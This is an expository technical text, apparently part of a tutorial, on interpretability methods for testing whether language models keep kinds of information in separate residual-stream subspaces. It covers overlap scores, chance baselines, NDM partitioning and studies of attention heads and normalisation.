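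Neuroscientists run a similar test on whole subspaces. Elsayed, Lara and colleagues (2016), in *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex*, recorded neurons in two monkeys as they prepared to reach for a target and then did so. They found the ten directions in which activity varied most during preparation and the ten in which it varied most during movement. The movement directions captured very little of the variance in the preparatory activity, and vice versa, although most neurons were active in both phases. The number of directions used affects the result. *Motor cortex flexibly deploys a high-dimensional repertoire of subskills* notes that two conditions can look separate when compared using a single direction, even if they share several others, and that they always look identical when compared using as many directions as there are neurons.

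Elsayed and colleagues also found that a linear transformation linked the preparatory activity to the movement that followed. So two subspaces can be at right angles and still carry related information. The topic and speaker parts of a language model's vectors might be related in this way if Bob usually talks about law.

### Removing one part

Researchers can try to remove the topic by subtracting from each vector its projection onto the topic subspace, which changes Alice on cooking from (3, 1, 4, 0) to (0, 0, 4, 0). They then train new probes on the edited vectors. If a new topic probe does better than guessing, the vectors still hold topic information outside the subspace. If a new speaker probe does worse than before, the subtraction also removed some speaker information. Reusing the old speaker probe would be misleading, because it may have relied on directions that were removed, even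 though the remaining ones carry the same information.

Removing any direction can do some damage, so the test also needs a control that removes the same number of random directions. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) includes this control. In a model with 128 numbers per vector, the paper identifies a direction that matters for tasks outside the training distribution. Removing it raised the loss on those tasks by up to 0.28 nats, which means the model's typical probability for the correct token fell by about a quarter. Removing random directions had almost no effect.

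A joint code can pass both the cross-test and the removal test. If the model stores the nine combinations of three topics and three speakers as points at equal distances from one another, the points span eight dimensions. Two dimensions distinguish the topics, averaged over speakers, two distinguish the speakers, averaged over topics, and the other four record which topic goes with which speaker. On balanced data, the topic probe finds the first two dimensions and the speaker probe finds the second two, and these planes are at right angles. Changing the speaker therefore doesn't change the topic probe's output, and removing the topic probe's plane leaves the speaker perfectly readable. These are the same results a factored code would give, although the probes miss the four dimensions that record the pairings.

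The vary-one procedure avoids this problem. It gives six dimensions for the topic and six for the speaker. Both sets include the four dimensions for combinations of topic and speaker, so a measure of overlap will detect them.

### The overlap formula

Let $P_A$ and $P_B$ be the matrices that project a vector onto subspaces $A$ and $B$, each with $k$ dimensions. Their overlap is

$$\text{overlap}(A, B) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(P_A P_B)}{k}$$

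where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. This is the score that Shai and colleagues used for their five processes, and they divide by the smaller dimension if the subspaces differ in size. In the joint code above it is 4/6, or 0.67, and in a factored code it is 0.

For two lines, the overlap is the squared cosine of the angle between them. For larger subspaces, it is the average squared cosine over pairs of directions, one from each subspace. The first pair is the two closest directions, the second is the closest pair at right angles to those, and so on. The average can hide a single closely aligned pair. If two 64-dimensional subspaces share one direction and are otherwise perpendicular, their overlap is only 1/64, or about 0.016, even though the largest cosine is 1. The largest cosine is therefore worth reporting too.

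The score also depends on how the researcher found the subspaces. In *Task Vector Geometry*, the subspace that a probe found for unfamiliar tasks overlapped substantially with the familiar-task subspace in layers 0 to 3, because the familiar-task subspace also carried some information about unfamiliar tasks. However, the direction that affected the loss was perpendicular to the familiar-task subspace. Probes can also be perpendicular to each other when they read different directions within a single part. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) trained probes on a Llama model to read periodic features of numbers, such as the remainder after division by 10. Almost all the probes were perpendicular to each other, yet many overlapped with the same subspace found by distributed alignment search (DAS), a method that trains a subspace so that patching it changes the output as a hypothesis predicts.

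### What counts as low overlap

The cosine between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or about 0.016, so about 99% of such pairs are within 2.3 degrees of a right angle. Two random 64-dimensional subspaces have an expected overlap of $k/d$ = 64/4096, also about 0.016, and even their closest pair of directions has a cosine of about 0.25. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports an average angle of 88.7 degrees between simulated random low-dimensional subspaces in about 4,000 dimensions. An angle of 88 degrees between a topic part and a speaker part is therefore what we'd expect if the two were oriented at random relative to each other.

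Training can still move the overlap between subspaces away from the chance level. *Flag Varieties* (2026) measured the overlap between the subspaces of different attention heads in GPT-2 small. Before training it was 0.083, which matches the 64/768 expected by chance, and after training it was higher in every layer. The overlap in Llama-3.2-1B was also above its chance level in every layer. In *Task Vector Geometry*, the overlap between the direction for unfamiliar tasks and the subspace for familiar tasks was 5 to 9 times the chance level early in training, and later fell to the chance level. That fall is better evidence of separation than the final value, because a random direction would also overlap at the chance level.

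The figure $k/d$ is correct only if a model uses all directions equally, but real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) found this kind of unevenness in the feature directions of a language model, most strongly in the middle layers. Suppose nearly all the variation is spread evenly among 100 of 4,096 dimensions. Two random 10-dimensional subspaces of those 100 dimensions have an expected overlap of 10/100, or 0.1, whereas $k/d$ gives 10/4096, or about 0.002. A measured overlap of 0.02 would then be five times lower than chance, even though it is about eight times higher than $k/d$.

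The chance level therefore has to come from the activations themselves:

1. Pool the activations for both kinds of information and compute their covariance matrix, which records how much they vary in each direction.
2. Draw random subspaces of the right size, favouring directions with more variance.
3. Compute the overlap for many such pairs, and see how often it is as low as the measured one.

Elsayed and colleagues sampled from the covariance of their recordings in this way and found that preparation and movement overlapped less than the random subspaces did, which supports active separation. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* uses 1,000 random subspaces for the same purpose. However, a baseline from real activations isn't always much higher than the simple one. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) picked 100 ordinary features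 at random from each layer of Gemma 2 2B, and the median angle between the layers' subspaces was still close to 90 degrees.

### Right angles depend on the inner product

An inner product defines lengths and angles in a vector space. The usual choice is the dot product, but *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) shows that training gives no reason to prefer it. A model's prediction depends on the dot product of a context vector $\lambda$ with a vector $\gamma$ for each possible next word. If you multiply every word vector by an invertible matrix $A$ and every context vector by the inverse transpose of $A$, these dot products stay the same, and so do the model's predictions. But the angles between word vectors can be very different.

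Suppose a model has "king" at (0, 0), "queen" at (1, 0), "roi" at (1, 1) and "reine" at (2, 1). The step from male to female is (1, 0) in both languages, and the step from English to French is (1, 1) for both sexes. These steps are 45 degrees apart. An equivalent model could put the four words at the corners of a square, where the steps would be at right angles.

Park and colleagues choose an inner product to settle the matter. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely without the other, as language and gender do in these four words. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not separable, because a word can't be both French and Russian. A causal inner product is one that makes all causally separable concepts orthogonal. To estimate it, they assume that the value of one such concept in a randomly chosen vocabulary word is uncorrelated with the value of the other.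 This leads to a formula that *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) applies to the languages inside a model:

$$\langle a, b \rangle_C = a^\top \Sigma^{-1} b$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the word vectors. For the four words above, $\Sigma^{-1}$ has rows (4, −4) and (−4, 8). Multiplying (1, 1) by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives (0, 4), whose dot product with (1, 0) is zero, so the two steps are orthogonal after all.

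The definition makes separable concepts orthogonal, so finding them at right angles doesn't by itself reveal anything about the model. The same inner product can be computed for untrained word vectors. Using it amounts to rescaling the space so that the word vectors vary equally in every direction, which is called whitening. Park and two of his co-authors, with Yibo Jiang, extended the approach to categories such as animals. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reported in response that randomly assembled categories form the same geometric shapes, and that after whitening, an untrained model's random word vectors have the same geometry as trained ones.

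*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) generalises the problem by classifying claims about linear representations according to which representations count as the same. If one model's representations are a stretched copy of another's, the two models are different for a claim about angles but the same for a claim about what a probe can read. Cross-tests don't depend on the inner product, because stretching the space and adjusting the probe to match leaves every probe score unchanged. Overlap scores and removal by projection do depend on it. The ordinary dot product is arguably the natural choice inside a transformer, because layer normalisation uses it to measure length. It is still good practice to report which inner product a result assumes and whether the result holds under another.

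### Splitting a vector into averages

Topic labels and speaker labels are expensive, but every token comes with a free label, its position. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, use this to split each residual stream vector into four components:

$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \mathrm{pos}_t + \mathrm{ctx}_c + \mathrm{resid}_{c,t}$$

Here $c$ is the text and $t$ the position. The first component, $\mu$, is the overall mean. The position component is the average over all texts at position $t$, minus $\mu$. The context component is the average over all positions in text $c$, minus $\mu$. The remainder is whatever is left. Two texts with two positions each are enough to see how it works:

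| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Mean over positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | (6, 8) | (4, 6) | (5, 7) |
| Text B | (6, 2) | (4, 4) | (5, 3) |
| Mean over texts | (6, 5) | (4, 5) | (5, 5) |

The overall mean is (5, 5). Position 1 contributes (6, 5) − (5, 5) = (1, 0), and text A contributes (5, 7) − (5, 5) = (0, 2). Adding these to the mean gives (6, 7), but the actual vector for text A at position 1 is (6, 8), so the remainder is (0, 1). The position component (1, 0) and the context component (0, 2) are orthogonal. Orthogonality is a finding about a model, because splitting the vectors this way doesn't guarantee it. If texts and positions both moved the vector along the first coordinate, the split would work equally well, and the cosine between the two components would be 1 or −1.

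Song and Zhong applied the split to four pretrained models, using web text, Wikipedia and, for some measurements, computer code. They summarise the result as near-orthogonality between position and context, but their scores differ a lot between models:

| Model | Numbers per vector | Where position enters | Relative size of position component | Cosine between position and context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
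| GPT-2 | 768 | Added to the starting vector | 0.76–0.84 | 0.04–0.05 |
| BERT | 768 | Added to the starting vector | 0.76–0.78 | 0.04–0.05 |
| BLOOM (560M) | 1,024 | Inside attention, at every layer | 0.30–0.31 | 0.15–0.16 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 4,096 | Inside attention, at every layer | 0.07–0.21 | 0.19–0.32 |

The paper gives a random baseline of about 0.1. GPT-2 and BERT score below it and BLOOM and Llama 2 score above it, so the claim of near-orthogonality holds for only two of the four models. GPT-2 and BERT add a position vector at the start, which may make position easier to keep separate, but this comparison can't establish that because the four models also differ in size and training data. The baseline is also weak because the paper describes the score as an average cosine in one place and a maximum in another, and these have very different chance levels. It also uses the same baseline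 for all widths, although random cosines are less than half as large in 4,096 dimensions as in 768. Later work such as *Flag Varieties* computes a separate chance level for each model, and by that standard Llama 2 would look even less orthogonal.

There is some evidence that attention heads use positional information differently from other information. Song and Zhong split GPT-2's attention scores into terms for position and terms for everything else. In the examples they show, the position term accounts for attention to neighbouring tokens and the other term for attention to identical tokens.

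### What averages can hide

Position and context can be mixed in individual texts even when their averages are orthogonal. In the small table, moving from position 1 to position 2 changes text A's vector by (−2, −2) and text B's by (−2, 2). Both changes are at 45 degrees to the context direction, (0, 1). The second numbers of these changes cancel in the average, leaving (−2, 0), which is perpendicular to the context direction. If context is read from the second number of each vector, the two texts are 6 apart at position 1 but only 2 apart at position 2.

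The remainder contains all of this mixing. Song and Zhong say it is "not negligible" and contains information about specific tokens, but that they did not study it closely. Much of what people mean by context is in the remainder. In a text about Alice and then Bob, the character under discussion depends on both the text and the position, so neither average can represent it. If a text switches from cooking to law halfway through, its context component is midway between the two topics and describes neither half.

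A researcher can look for such mixing by measuring the change within each text before averaging. For topic and speaker, this means applying the vary-one procedure to versions of the same passage that differ only in speaker.

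## Searching for parts without choosing them in advance

Probes, cross-tests and overlap scores all require a researcher to choose what to look for, such as topic and speaker, in advance. A model may divide its vectors in ways nobody has thought to label, so Huang and Hahn try to find the division from the vectors alone. Their method, neighbor distance minimization (NDM), takes a large collection of unlabelled residual stream vectors and returns an orthogonal matrix and a list of block sizes. Any orthogonal matrix gives a valid partition, so NDM needs a criterion for choosing among them. Huang and Hahn derive one from an argument about which features can share space.

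### Which features can overlap

Huang and Hahn reason that speakers' names can overlap because they are mutually exclusive, while topic and speaker need separate space. They suggest that mutual exclusivity may be a more fundamental condition for superposition than sparsity. Sparsity describes each feature by itself, but overlap causes damage when two overlapping features are active in the same vector.

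A network could represent five features as five directions spread evenly around a plane. If only one feature is active, the direction of the vector identifies it. If two features that aren't neighbours are both active at full strength, their sum points exactly along the direction of the feature between them, with a length of 0.62. The network would then detect that feature, which is absent, and respond only weakly to the two that are present.

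Huang and Hahn think groups of mutually exclusive features are very common in text. For example, the previous token can be only one word, and the sum of two digits can have only one value.

They tested the argument on a small network of the kind used in "Toy Models of Superposition". The network had to compress 40 features into 12 numbers and recover them. The features came in two groups of 20. In each group, one randomly chosen feature was active 75% of the time, and none was active otherwise. The trained network stored each group in five dimensions. Feature directions overlapped within a group, but every feature in one group was at right angles to every feature in the other. The network recovered about 94% of the variance.

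Other runs show where the argument stops working. When each group was active only 25% of the time, both were active together in about 6% of examples instead of 56%, and the groups were less close to being at right angles. When the network had four groups and only 10 dimensions, the two largest groups overlapped. By the same logic, a language model's representations of the state of a chess game and the ingredients of a recipe could overlap, because few texts contain both.

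### How neighbours reveal the right cut

Huang and Hahn explain the search with an example in three dimensions. Three mutually exclusive features lie in the xy plane, and two more lie along the z axis. Each data point is the sum of one feature from each group, at varying strengths.

The right cut separates the xy plane from the z axis. Projected onto the xy plane, the points lie on three spokes, so each has close neighbours. A wrong cut might separate the xz plane from the y axis. The xz plane mixes the two groups, so the points spread out over an area. With spokes 120 degrees apart, z features that point up and down, and all strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average distance to the nearest neighbour among 1,000 points is about 0.0015 on the spokes and 0.026 in the xz plane. The remaining axis adds about 0.001 in either case, so the right cut gives a much smaller total.

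If a block encodes only topic, a text in which Alice discusses cooking can have a close neighbour in which Bob discusses cooking. If the block encodes both topic and speaker, a close neighbour must also have Alice discussing cooking, and such texts are rarer.

NDM looks for the matrix $R$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathrm{dist}\left(\hat h_n^{(s)},\, \hat h_{n^*}^{(s)}\right) \qquad \text{subject to } R^\top R = I$$

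Here $\hat h_n = R h_n$ is vector $n$ after rotation, $\hat h_n^{(s)}$ is its block $s$, and $n^*$ is the vector whose block $s$ is nearest to that block. A vector can have a different nearest neighbour in each block. The distance is Euclidean.

The formula takes the block sizes as given, so NDM needs another procedure to choose them. For GPT-2 Small, which has 768 numbers per vector, the best-performing version works like this:

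1. Start with $R$ as the identity matrix and 24 blocks of 32 dimensions each.
2. Rotate a batch of vectors and, for each block, search about 410,000 vectors for the nearest neighbours.
3. Adjust $R$ by gradient descent to shrink those distances, while keeping it orthogonal.
4. After 20,000 steps, and every 8,000 steps from then on, estimate the mutual information between each pair of blocks, which measures how much one block reveals about the other. Merge pairs that share too much for their size.
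5. Stop when no pair exceeds the threshold.

A slightly different version of NDM, applied to the small network's 12-number vectors, found two blocks of six dimensions, each depending almost entirely on one group of features. The partitions were imperfect for networks with 160 and 400 features because the search sometimes got stuck before reaching the best rotation.

Huang and Hahn also give a justification that doesn't assume groups of exclusive features. The distance to the nearest neighbour is a rough guide to entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a quantity is. The total correlation between blocks $X_1, \dots, X_S$ is

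$$C = \sum_{s=1}^{S} H(X_s) - H(X_1, \dots, X_S)$$

where $H$ is entropy. Rotation doesn't change the last term, so lowering the entropy of the separate blocks makes them more independent of one another. The link is approximate, since the entropy estimate uses the logarithm of the distance and NDM uses the distance itself.

If Bob nearly always talks about law, the topic and speaker blocks share so much information that NDM may merge them, even if the model keeps them at right angles. Huang and Hahn expected this problem with attributes such as a city's country and continent, so they didn't evaluate the method on such pairs.

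### Do the blocks match known computations?

There is no list of correct blocks for real language models, so Huang and Hahn used two tasks for which earlier researchers had traced the flow of information through GPT-2 Small. In one, the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the other, it continues "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32.

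For each test, they changed one kind of information in the input, such as the order of the names. They then patched the resulting vectors into the original run one block at a time and measured how much each block changed the output. If the partition is right, a single block should account for most of the effect.

Huang and Hahn summarised the result with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 when all blocks have the same effect and approaches 1 when a single block accounts for the whole effect. In the test with the years, one of the 13 blocks lowered the probability of a valid answer by 0.30, the next largest effect was 0.05, and the coefficient was 0.72. From examples like this, they set 0.6 as the threshold for a satisfactory result.

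A partition could score well by having one huge block that contains everything. They therefore also calculated the coefficient after dividing each effect by the block's number of dimensions, and again after dividing it by the block's variance. The last column averages all three versions over the five tests, while the other columns show the undivided effects:

| Partition | Previous token, layer 4 | Place of the repeated name, layer 6 | Place of the repeated name, layer 8 | The repeated name itself, layer 8 | Starting year, layer 9 | Average, all versions |
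|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDM | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Feature clusters | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| PCA, better version | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Random rotation | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.21 |

The random rotation used the same block sizes as NDM, so the sizes alone don't explain NDM's higher score. The feature baseline is a stronger comparison. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Huang and Hahn grouped similar directions into clusters and built orthogonal blocks from them.

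The feature baseline scored higher than NDM on the undivided effects in both layer 8 tests. After division by the number of dimensions, NDM scored higher, with 0.70 and 0.55 against the baseline's 0.39 and 0.31. This suggests that the baseline's effects were concentrated in large blocks, which may contain a lot of other information. After division by variance, the baseline still scored higher in the test on the place of the repeated name, with 0.54 against 0.38.

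Layer 8 matters most for testing whether the parts are separate, because it is the only layer where the tests change two kinds of information. At the other layers, a high score shows that one kind of information is concentrated in a block, but that block might also hold several other kinds. NDM's two lowest undivided scores are both from layer 8. Its score of 0.50 for the name itself is below the threshold Huang and Hahn set, so several blocks contributed to that effect.

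The average of 0.71 is also somewhat optimistic, because Huang and Hahn chose the settings on the same five tests. They tried 24 combinations, with averages from 0.52 to 0.71 and a mean of about 0.63. They chose the feature baseline's settings the same way, and 22 of the 24 NDM runs still beat its best average of 0.56. With vectors from OpenWebText, which resembles GPT-2's training data, the averages for the two best settings fell from 0.71 to about 0.6. A fairer estimate would come from choosing the settings on the sentences about Mary and John and then scoring the partition on the years.

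Patching a subspace can give misleading results. Huang and Hahn argue that this is less likely when the blocks share little information, because new combinations of their contents are less likely to be unnatural.

### What the blocks contain

To interpret a block, Huang and Hahn took its contents at one token and searched about 1.2 million other tokens for close matches. They then read the matching texts to find what the texts had in common. For the token "a" in a passage about software licences, one block at layer 4 matched other occurrences of "a", and a second matched tokens that came after "under". A third matched tokens near position 118, and a fourth matched passages about licences and permission. Each of these blocks held the same kind of information for other tokens too.

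So GPT-2 Small seems to have a part for the topic, which takes up 32 of the 768 dimensions at layer 4. But this interpretation comes from reading examples, and none of the five patching tests changed the topic.

The rest of the layer is less neatly divided. Five of its 11 blocks, totaling 512 dimensions, hold slightly different information about the last few tokens. If the current word is fairly uncommon and has appeared before, another block records the repetition. Otherwise that block holds the current word. Huang and Hahn suggest that the model may fill the block with a default value when there is no repetition, or that NDM failed to separate two parts. They found no clear meaning for two blocks at layer 4 and four of the 13 at layer 9.

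The starting block size of 32 dimensions may explain some of this. NDM can merge blocks but never splits them, so a property with few values, such as whether a text is positive or negative, has to share a block with something else. NDM also assumes that meaningful parts are orthogonal, so it can't test whether they are.

### Two sources for the same answer

Huang and Hahn also applied NDM to Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B, two larger models with no detailed map of their computations. They wrote prompts that contradict what the models have learned. For example, one prompt contains "Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature" and later "Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in". A model can complete the second sentence by copying "Literature" from the context or recalling "Physics" from training.

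The researchers disrupted prompts in two ways. Replacing both mentions of Planck with an invented person prevented the model from using its stored knowledge about him, but it could still copy from the first sentence. Replacing only the first mention let the model use its stored knowledge but left it nothing about Planck to copy from the context. The researchers then patched one block at a time, at every token position, with vectors from the disrupted prompts.

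Without patching, Qwen chose the answer from the context about 60% of the time. Patching a 256-dimensional block with vectors from the first kind of disruption raised this to 100%, while vectors from the second kind had no effect. A separate 64-dimensional block affected only the use of context. In Gemma, too, some blocks had a strong effect under one disruption and almost none under the other. When the researchers divided the vectors in other ways, including random rotations and PCA, a block that had an effect under one disruption usually had an effect under the other too.

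This is better evidence of separation than most of the GPT-2 tests, because it compares two mechanisms at the same layer. But the blocks may not contain the competing answers. A block might instead hold the name that the model uses to look up a fact, or a signal that the name has appeared before. Huang and Hahn therefore say only that the blocks mediate the two mechanisms. They again picked the best of several settings, and they used preliminary patching experiments to choose the layers.

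### Features that need several dimensions

The feature baseline in the GPT-2 tests adapts a method that Engels, Michaud and colleagues used in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024). They were looking for individual features that need more than one dimension, not trying to divide up the whole vector.

They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two pieces that are either statistically independent or never active together. Their example of the first kind is latitude and longitude, and their example of the second is breeds of dog. The days of the week, by contrast, can form a circle. The circle's two coordinates depend on each other, and a model needs both to tell which day it is.

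Engels and colleagues propose a version of superposition in which the overlapping units are irreducible features rather than single directions, and each feature has its own subspace, nearly orthogonal to the others. NDM instead searches for a way to divide the whole space into a small number of exactly orthogonal blocks.

Huang and Hahn compare their groups to these irreducible features, but the definitions don't match. A set of mutually exclusive features is reducible under the definition above, like the breeds of dog. A block for the current token would therefore be one part under NDM but many separate features under the definition used by Engels and colleagues, and the weekday circle might be one of those features.

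Engels and colleagues looked for such features by clustering the directions of sparse autoencoders and testing each cluster for irreducibility. In GPT-2, the clusters for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century all formed circles and ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000. They also found circles for weekdays and months in Mistral 7B, a larger model.

They then asked models questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29. At the token for the starting day, the researchers moved the vector's position on the circle to another day and set the rest of the vector to its average over all the prompts. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as patching the whole vector. The circle therefore carries enough information for the model to do the task, although the experiment doesn't show that the circle is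 separate from everything else at that token. GPT-2 also has a weekday circle but got only 8 of the 49 right, so a model can have a clean part without being able to use it for a given task.

The plane found by clustering also worked better at a second layer than one fitted to the weekday prompts. At layer 8 of Mistral, changing the day within the clustered plane raised the new answer's score to 2.01 above the old one's, compared with 2.58 for the fitted plane. When the researchers reused both planes at layer 6, the clustered one still gave a lead of 2.32, while the fitted one had almost no effect. So labels aren't always an advantage in finding a part. However, Engels and colleagues found few interpretable features of this kind, and don't know whether few exist or their method missed others.

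### When a cut says something about the model

A division of the vectors into parts is evidence about the model when it leads to a result that doesn't follow automatically from how the division was made, and that a comparable division along other directions doesn't reproduce. For NDM, the comparable divisions were random rotations with the same block sizes.

The four-way split in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) is a harder case because it fixes the pieces by definition. The first piece, P, is the projection onto the output direction of the token the model is about to predict. D contains the few directions in which the remainder varies most across a set of prompts, and S contains the next few. F is everything else, usually thousands of dimensions. The order of the pieces by variance therefore follows from how they are defined.

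In all ten instruction-tuned models, the vectors form the tightest local clusters in D and the loosest in F, a result that isn't built into the method. A control that ordered directions by variance alone, without using the predicted token, reproduced 80% of the difference between D and F on short questions that differed mainly in wording, but only 46% on a varied set that included code, mathematics and several languages. Variance therefore explains much of the pattern on similar prompts, and the predicted token seems to matter more when the prompts are diverse. The paper notes that the control also grouped the directions differently, so the comparison can't isolate the role of the predicted token.

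The paper also tested how the pieces affect the text a model writes. It scrambled one piece by applying a fixed random rotation within it at every generation step, about 70% of the way through the network. With D scrambled, the output first differed from the original after 1.17 tokens on average, and 42% of responses changed in kind, for example from a story to writing advice. With S scrambled, the first difference came after 5.63 tokens, and only 9% changed in kind. Scrambling 12 random dimensions had a weaker effect than either.

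Behaviour therefore changes at the boundary between D and S. But D has more variance by definition, so rotating it may disturb the vector more, and the random control matched D only in the number of dimensions. Behaviour hardly changes across the boundary between S and F. Scrambling the highest-variance directions inside F produced the first difference after 6.52 tokens, which is statistically indistinguishable from the result for S. The paper so treats the four pieces as a coordinate system for measurement and doesn't claim that the model has four modules.

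## Checking which components read and write each part

A division of the residual stream matters to how a model works only if its attention heads and MLPs treat the parts differently. Researchers can check some of this from the weights alone, which are the same for every text.

### What a head's matrices let through

An attention head can use only what its matrices pass on. If $x$ is the vector at the current position and $y$ is the vector at an earlier one, the head computes

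$$\text{score} = (W_Q\, x) \cdot (W_K\, y), \qquad \text{message} = W_O W_V\, y$$

The score sets the attention weight, and the head adds the message in proportion to that weight. In Llama-2-7b, a vector has 4,096 numbers, but a query, key or value has only 128, so the matrix that produces each of them ignores at least 3,968 dimensions of the vector.

Suppose that, in the four-number example, a head's query, key and value matrices all have the rows (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0). Each keeps the first two numbers, the topic, and drops the speaker. If Bob is now talking about cooking, the query is (3, 1), and the earlier tokens get these scores:

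| Earlier token | Vector | Key | Score | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice on cooking | (3, 1, 4, 0) | (3, 1) | 10 | 49% |
| Bob on cooking | (3, 1, 0, 2) | (3, 1) | 10 | 49% |
| Alice on law | (1, 3, 4, 0) | (1, 3) | 6 | 1% |
| Bob on law | (1, 3, 0, 2) | (1, 3) | 6 | 1% |

The speaker has no effect on which tokens this head selects or on what it copies from them. If the value matrix kept the last two numbers instead, the head would still select tokens by topic but would copy the speaker. The output matrix can write the copied numbers anywhere, including over the speaker part. A full check therefore has to cover the query, key, value and output matrices.

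A good way to test which parts a head reads is to multiply its value matrix by directions from each part and compare the lengths of the results. Looking for zeros in the weights won't work if the vectors are rotated. With the rotation in the earlier table, the same head needs a value matrix with rows (½, ½, ½, ½) and (½, −½, ½, −½), which has no zeros even though the head's output doesn't depend on the speaker.

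In a trained model those lengths are rarely exactly zero, so the test needs a baseline, such as the head's response to random directions. Each head reads only a small part of the space, so finding one that doesn't read the speaker is weak evidence. Better evidence would be a group of heads that respond strongly to the topic plane and weakly to the speaker plane, with a larger gap between the two than between random planes of the same size. MLPs are harder to test because their neurons are nonlinear. For example, a neuron that is active only when Bob talks about cooking depends on both speaker and topic, but its response to either one alone could be zero.

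### How normalisation couples the parts

The head in the example reads the raw vectors. In most current models, layer normalisation divides each vector by its length before a head reads it. The vector for Alice on cooking has a length of √26, or 5.10, and the vector for Bob on cooking has a length of √14, or 3.74. After the division, the topic part is (0.59, 0.20) for Alice and (0.80, 0.27) for Bob. It points in the same direction for both speakers, but it is 36% longer for Bob.

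Normalisation can change which token a head attends to. Suppose the query is (3, 1), for cooking, and the two tokens are Alice on cooking and Bob on law. Without normalisation, their scores are 10 and 6. When the keys come from normalised vectors, the scores are 1.96 and 1.60, so the cooking token still scores higher. But if Alice's speaker part were (7, 0) instead of (4, 0), the scores would be 1.30 and 1.60, and the head would attend more to the law token, even though its matrices ignore the speaker part.

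Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024), in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, work out when this can't happen. Attention heads can read parts without interference only if two conditions hold:

1. Each part has a constant length, whatever it currently encodes.
2. The parts are at right angles to one another.

Together, these conditions give every combination of topic and speaker the same total length, so normalisation rescales them all equally. In the example, the parts are already at right angles and the two topics are equally long, so changing Bob from (0, 2) to (0, 4) would satisfy both conditions.

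Menary and colleagues call this structure "orthogonal spheres". Each part loses one dimension, because its length can no longer carry information. For example, a topic plane could encode the topic as an angle but couldn't also encode the model's certainty as a length. The belief planes that Shai and colleagues found seem to break the first condition, since a belief moves away from the centre of its triangle as the evidence becomes clearer. Unless something else in the vector compensates, a change in certainty about one process will slightly rescale the beliefs about the others.

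A different design avoids most of the problem. If the model normalises the queries, keys and values instead of the vectors they come from, the parts no longer need to have constant lengths or be at right angles to each other. They only need to be linearly independent, meaning that no part can be built from the others. Menary and colleagues trained small transformers of both kinds on addition problems. On familiar problems, the standard design got 91.4% of tokens right and the alternative got 91.0%. The alternative makes separation easier, but it generalised worse on this task. Its accuracy was 82.5% on problems moderately harder than those in training, compared with 87.5% for the standard design, and 46.8% on the hardest ones, compared with 66.7%.

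In the standard model, 90% of the vectors that heads attended to were within 20% of the median length. The spread was wider in the alternative model, as the theory predicts, though the difference was smaller in one of the variations the researchers trained. To see how much such differences matter, they added random noise to the lengths of the standard model's queries, keys and values. Noise of 1% in every layer reduced accuracy by at least 10%. Heads that put nearly all their attention on one token were more robust. It took 11% noise to make 1% of these heads switch to a different token, which the paper calls circuit collapse. In two other versions of the model, it took only 7.5% and 5.5%.

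The noise was artificial, and Menary and colleagues did not observe one part interfering with another in a trained model. The size of any real effect depends on how much of the vector's length comes from the changing part. If the speaker part accounts for 1% of the squared length, removing it makes everything else only 0.5% longer after normalisation. Normalisation is therefore a serious concern only for the few directions that dominate the vector's length. Researchers can check whether a part is one of these by comparing the vector's length before and after that part changes.

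### Heads that copy meaning and heads that copy spelling

If some heads are known to read one kind of information, their weights can be used to find where that information is. In earlier work, Feucht and others had identified two groups of heads that copy words from earlier in the text. "Concept induction heads" copy a word's meaning, and "token induction heads" copy the exact token. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, used these groups to separate meaning from spelling in Llama-2-7b:

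1. Take the 80 strongest concept heads, out of 1,024 heads in the model, and add up their matrices $W_O W_V$. The sum is the "concept lens". The 80 strongest token heads give the "token lens" in the same way.
2. Run the model on a word after a fixed phrase, such as "She travelled to Athens", and save the residual stream vector at the last token.
3. Multiply the saved vector by one of the lenses.
4. Calculate Athens − Greece + China from the transformed vectors, and check whether the closest word on the task's list is Beijing.

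The concept lens gave the right word 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the untransformed vectors. On capital cities, the arithmetic was as accurate as the model's own answers after five worked examples. A lens made from all the heads in the model did worse than the concept lens on capitals and on family words such as "uncle" and "aunt". The token lens was best at changes of spelling, such as "code" to "coding".

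This crossover is the strongest part of the evidence because both lenses combine 80 heads, so the number of heads can't explain why one is better for meaning and the other for spelling. But for adverbs, comparatives and superlatives, neither lens beat the one made from all heads. Plural nouns worked with both lenses, perhaps because "cows" differs from "cow" in both meaning and spelling, whereas plural verbs worked only with the token lens.

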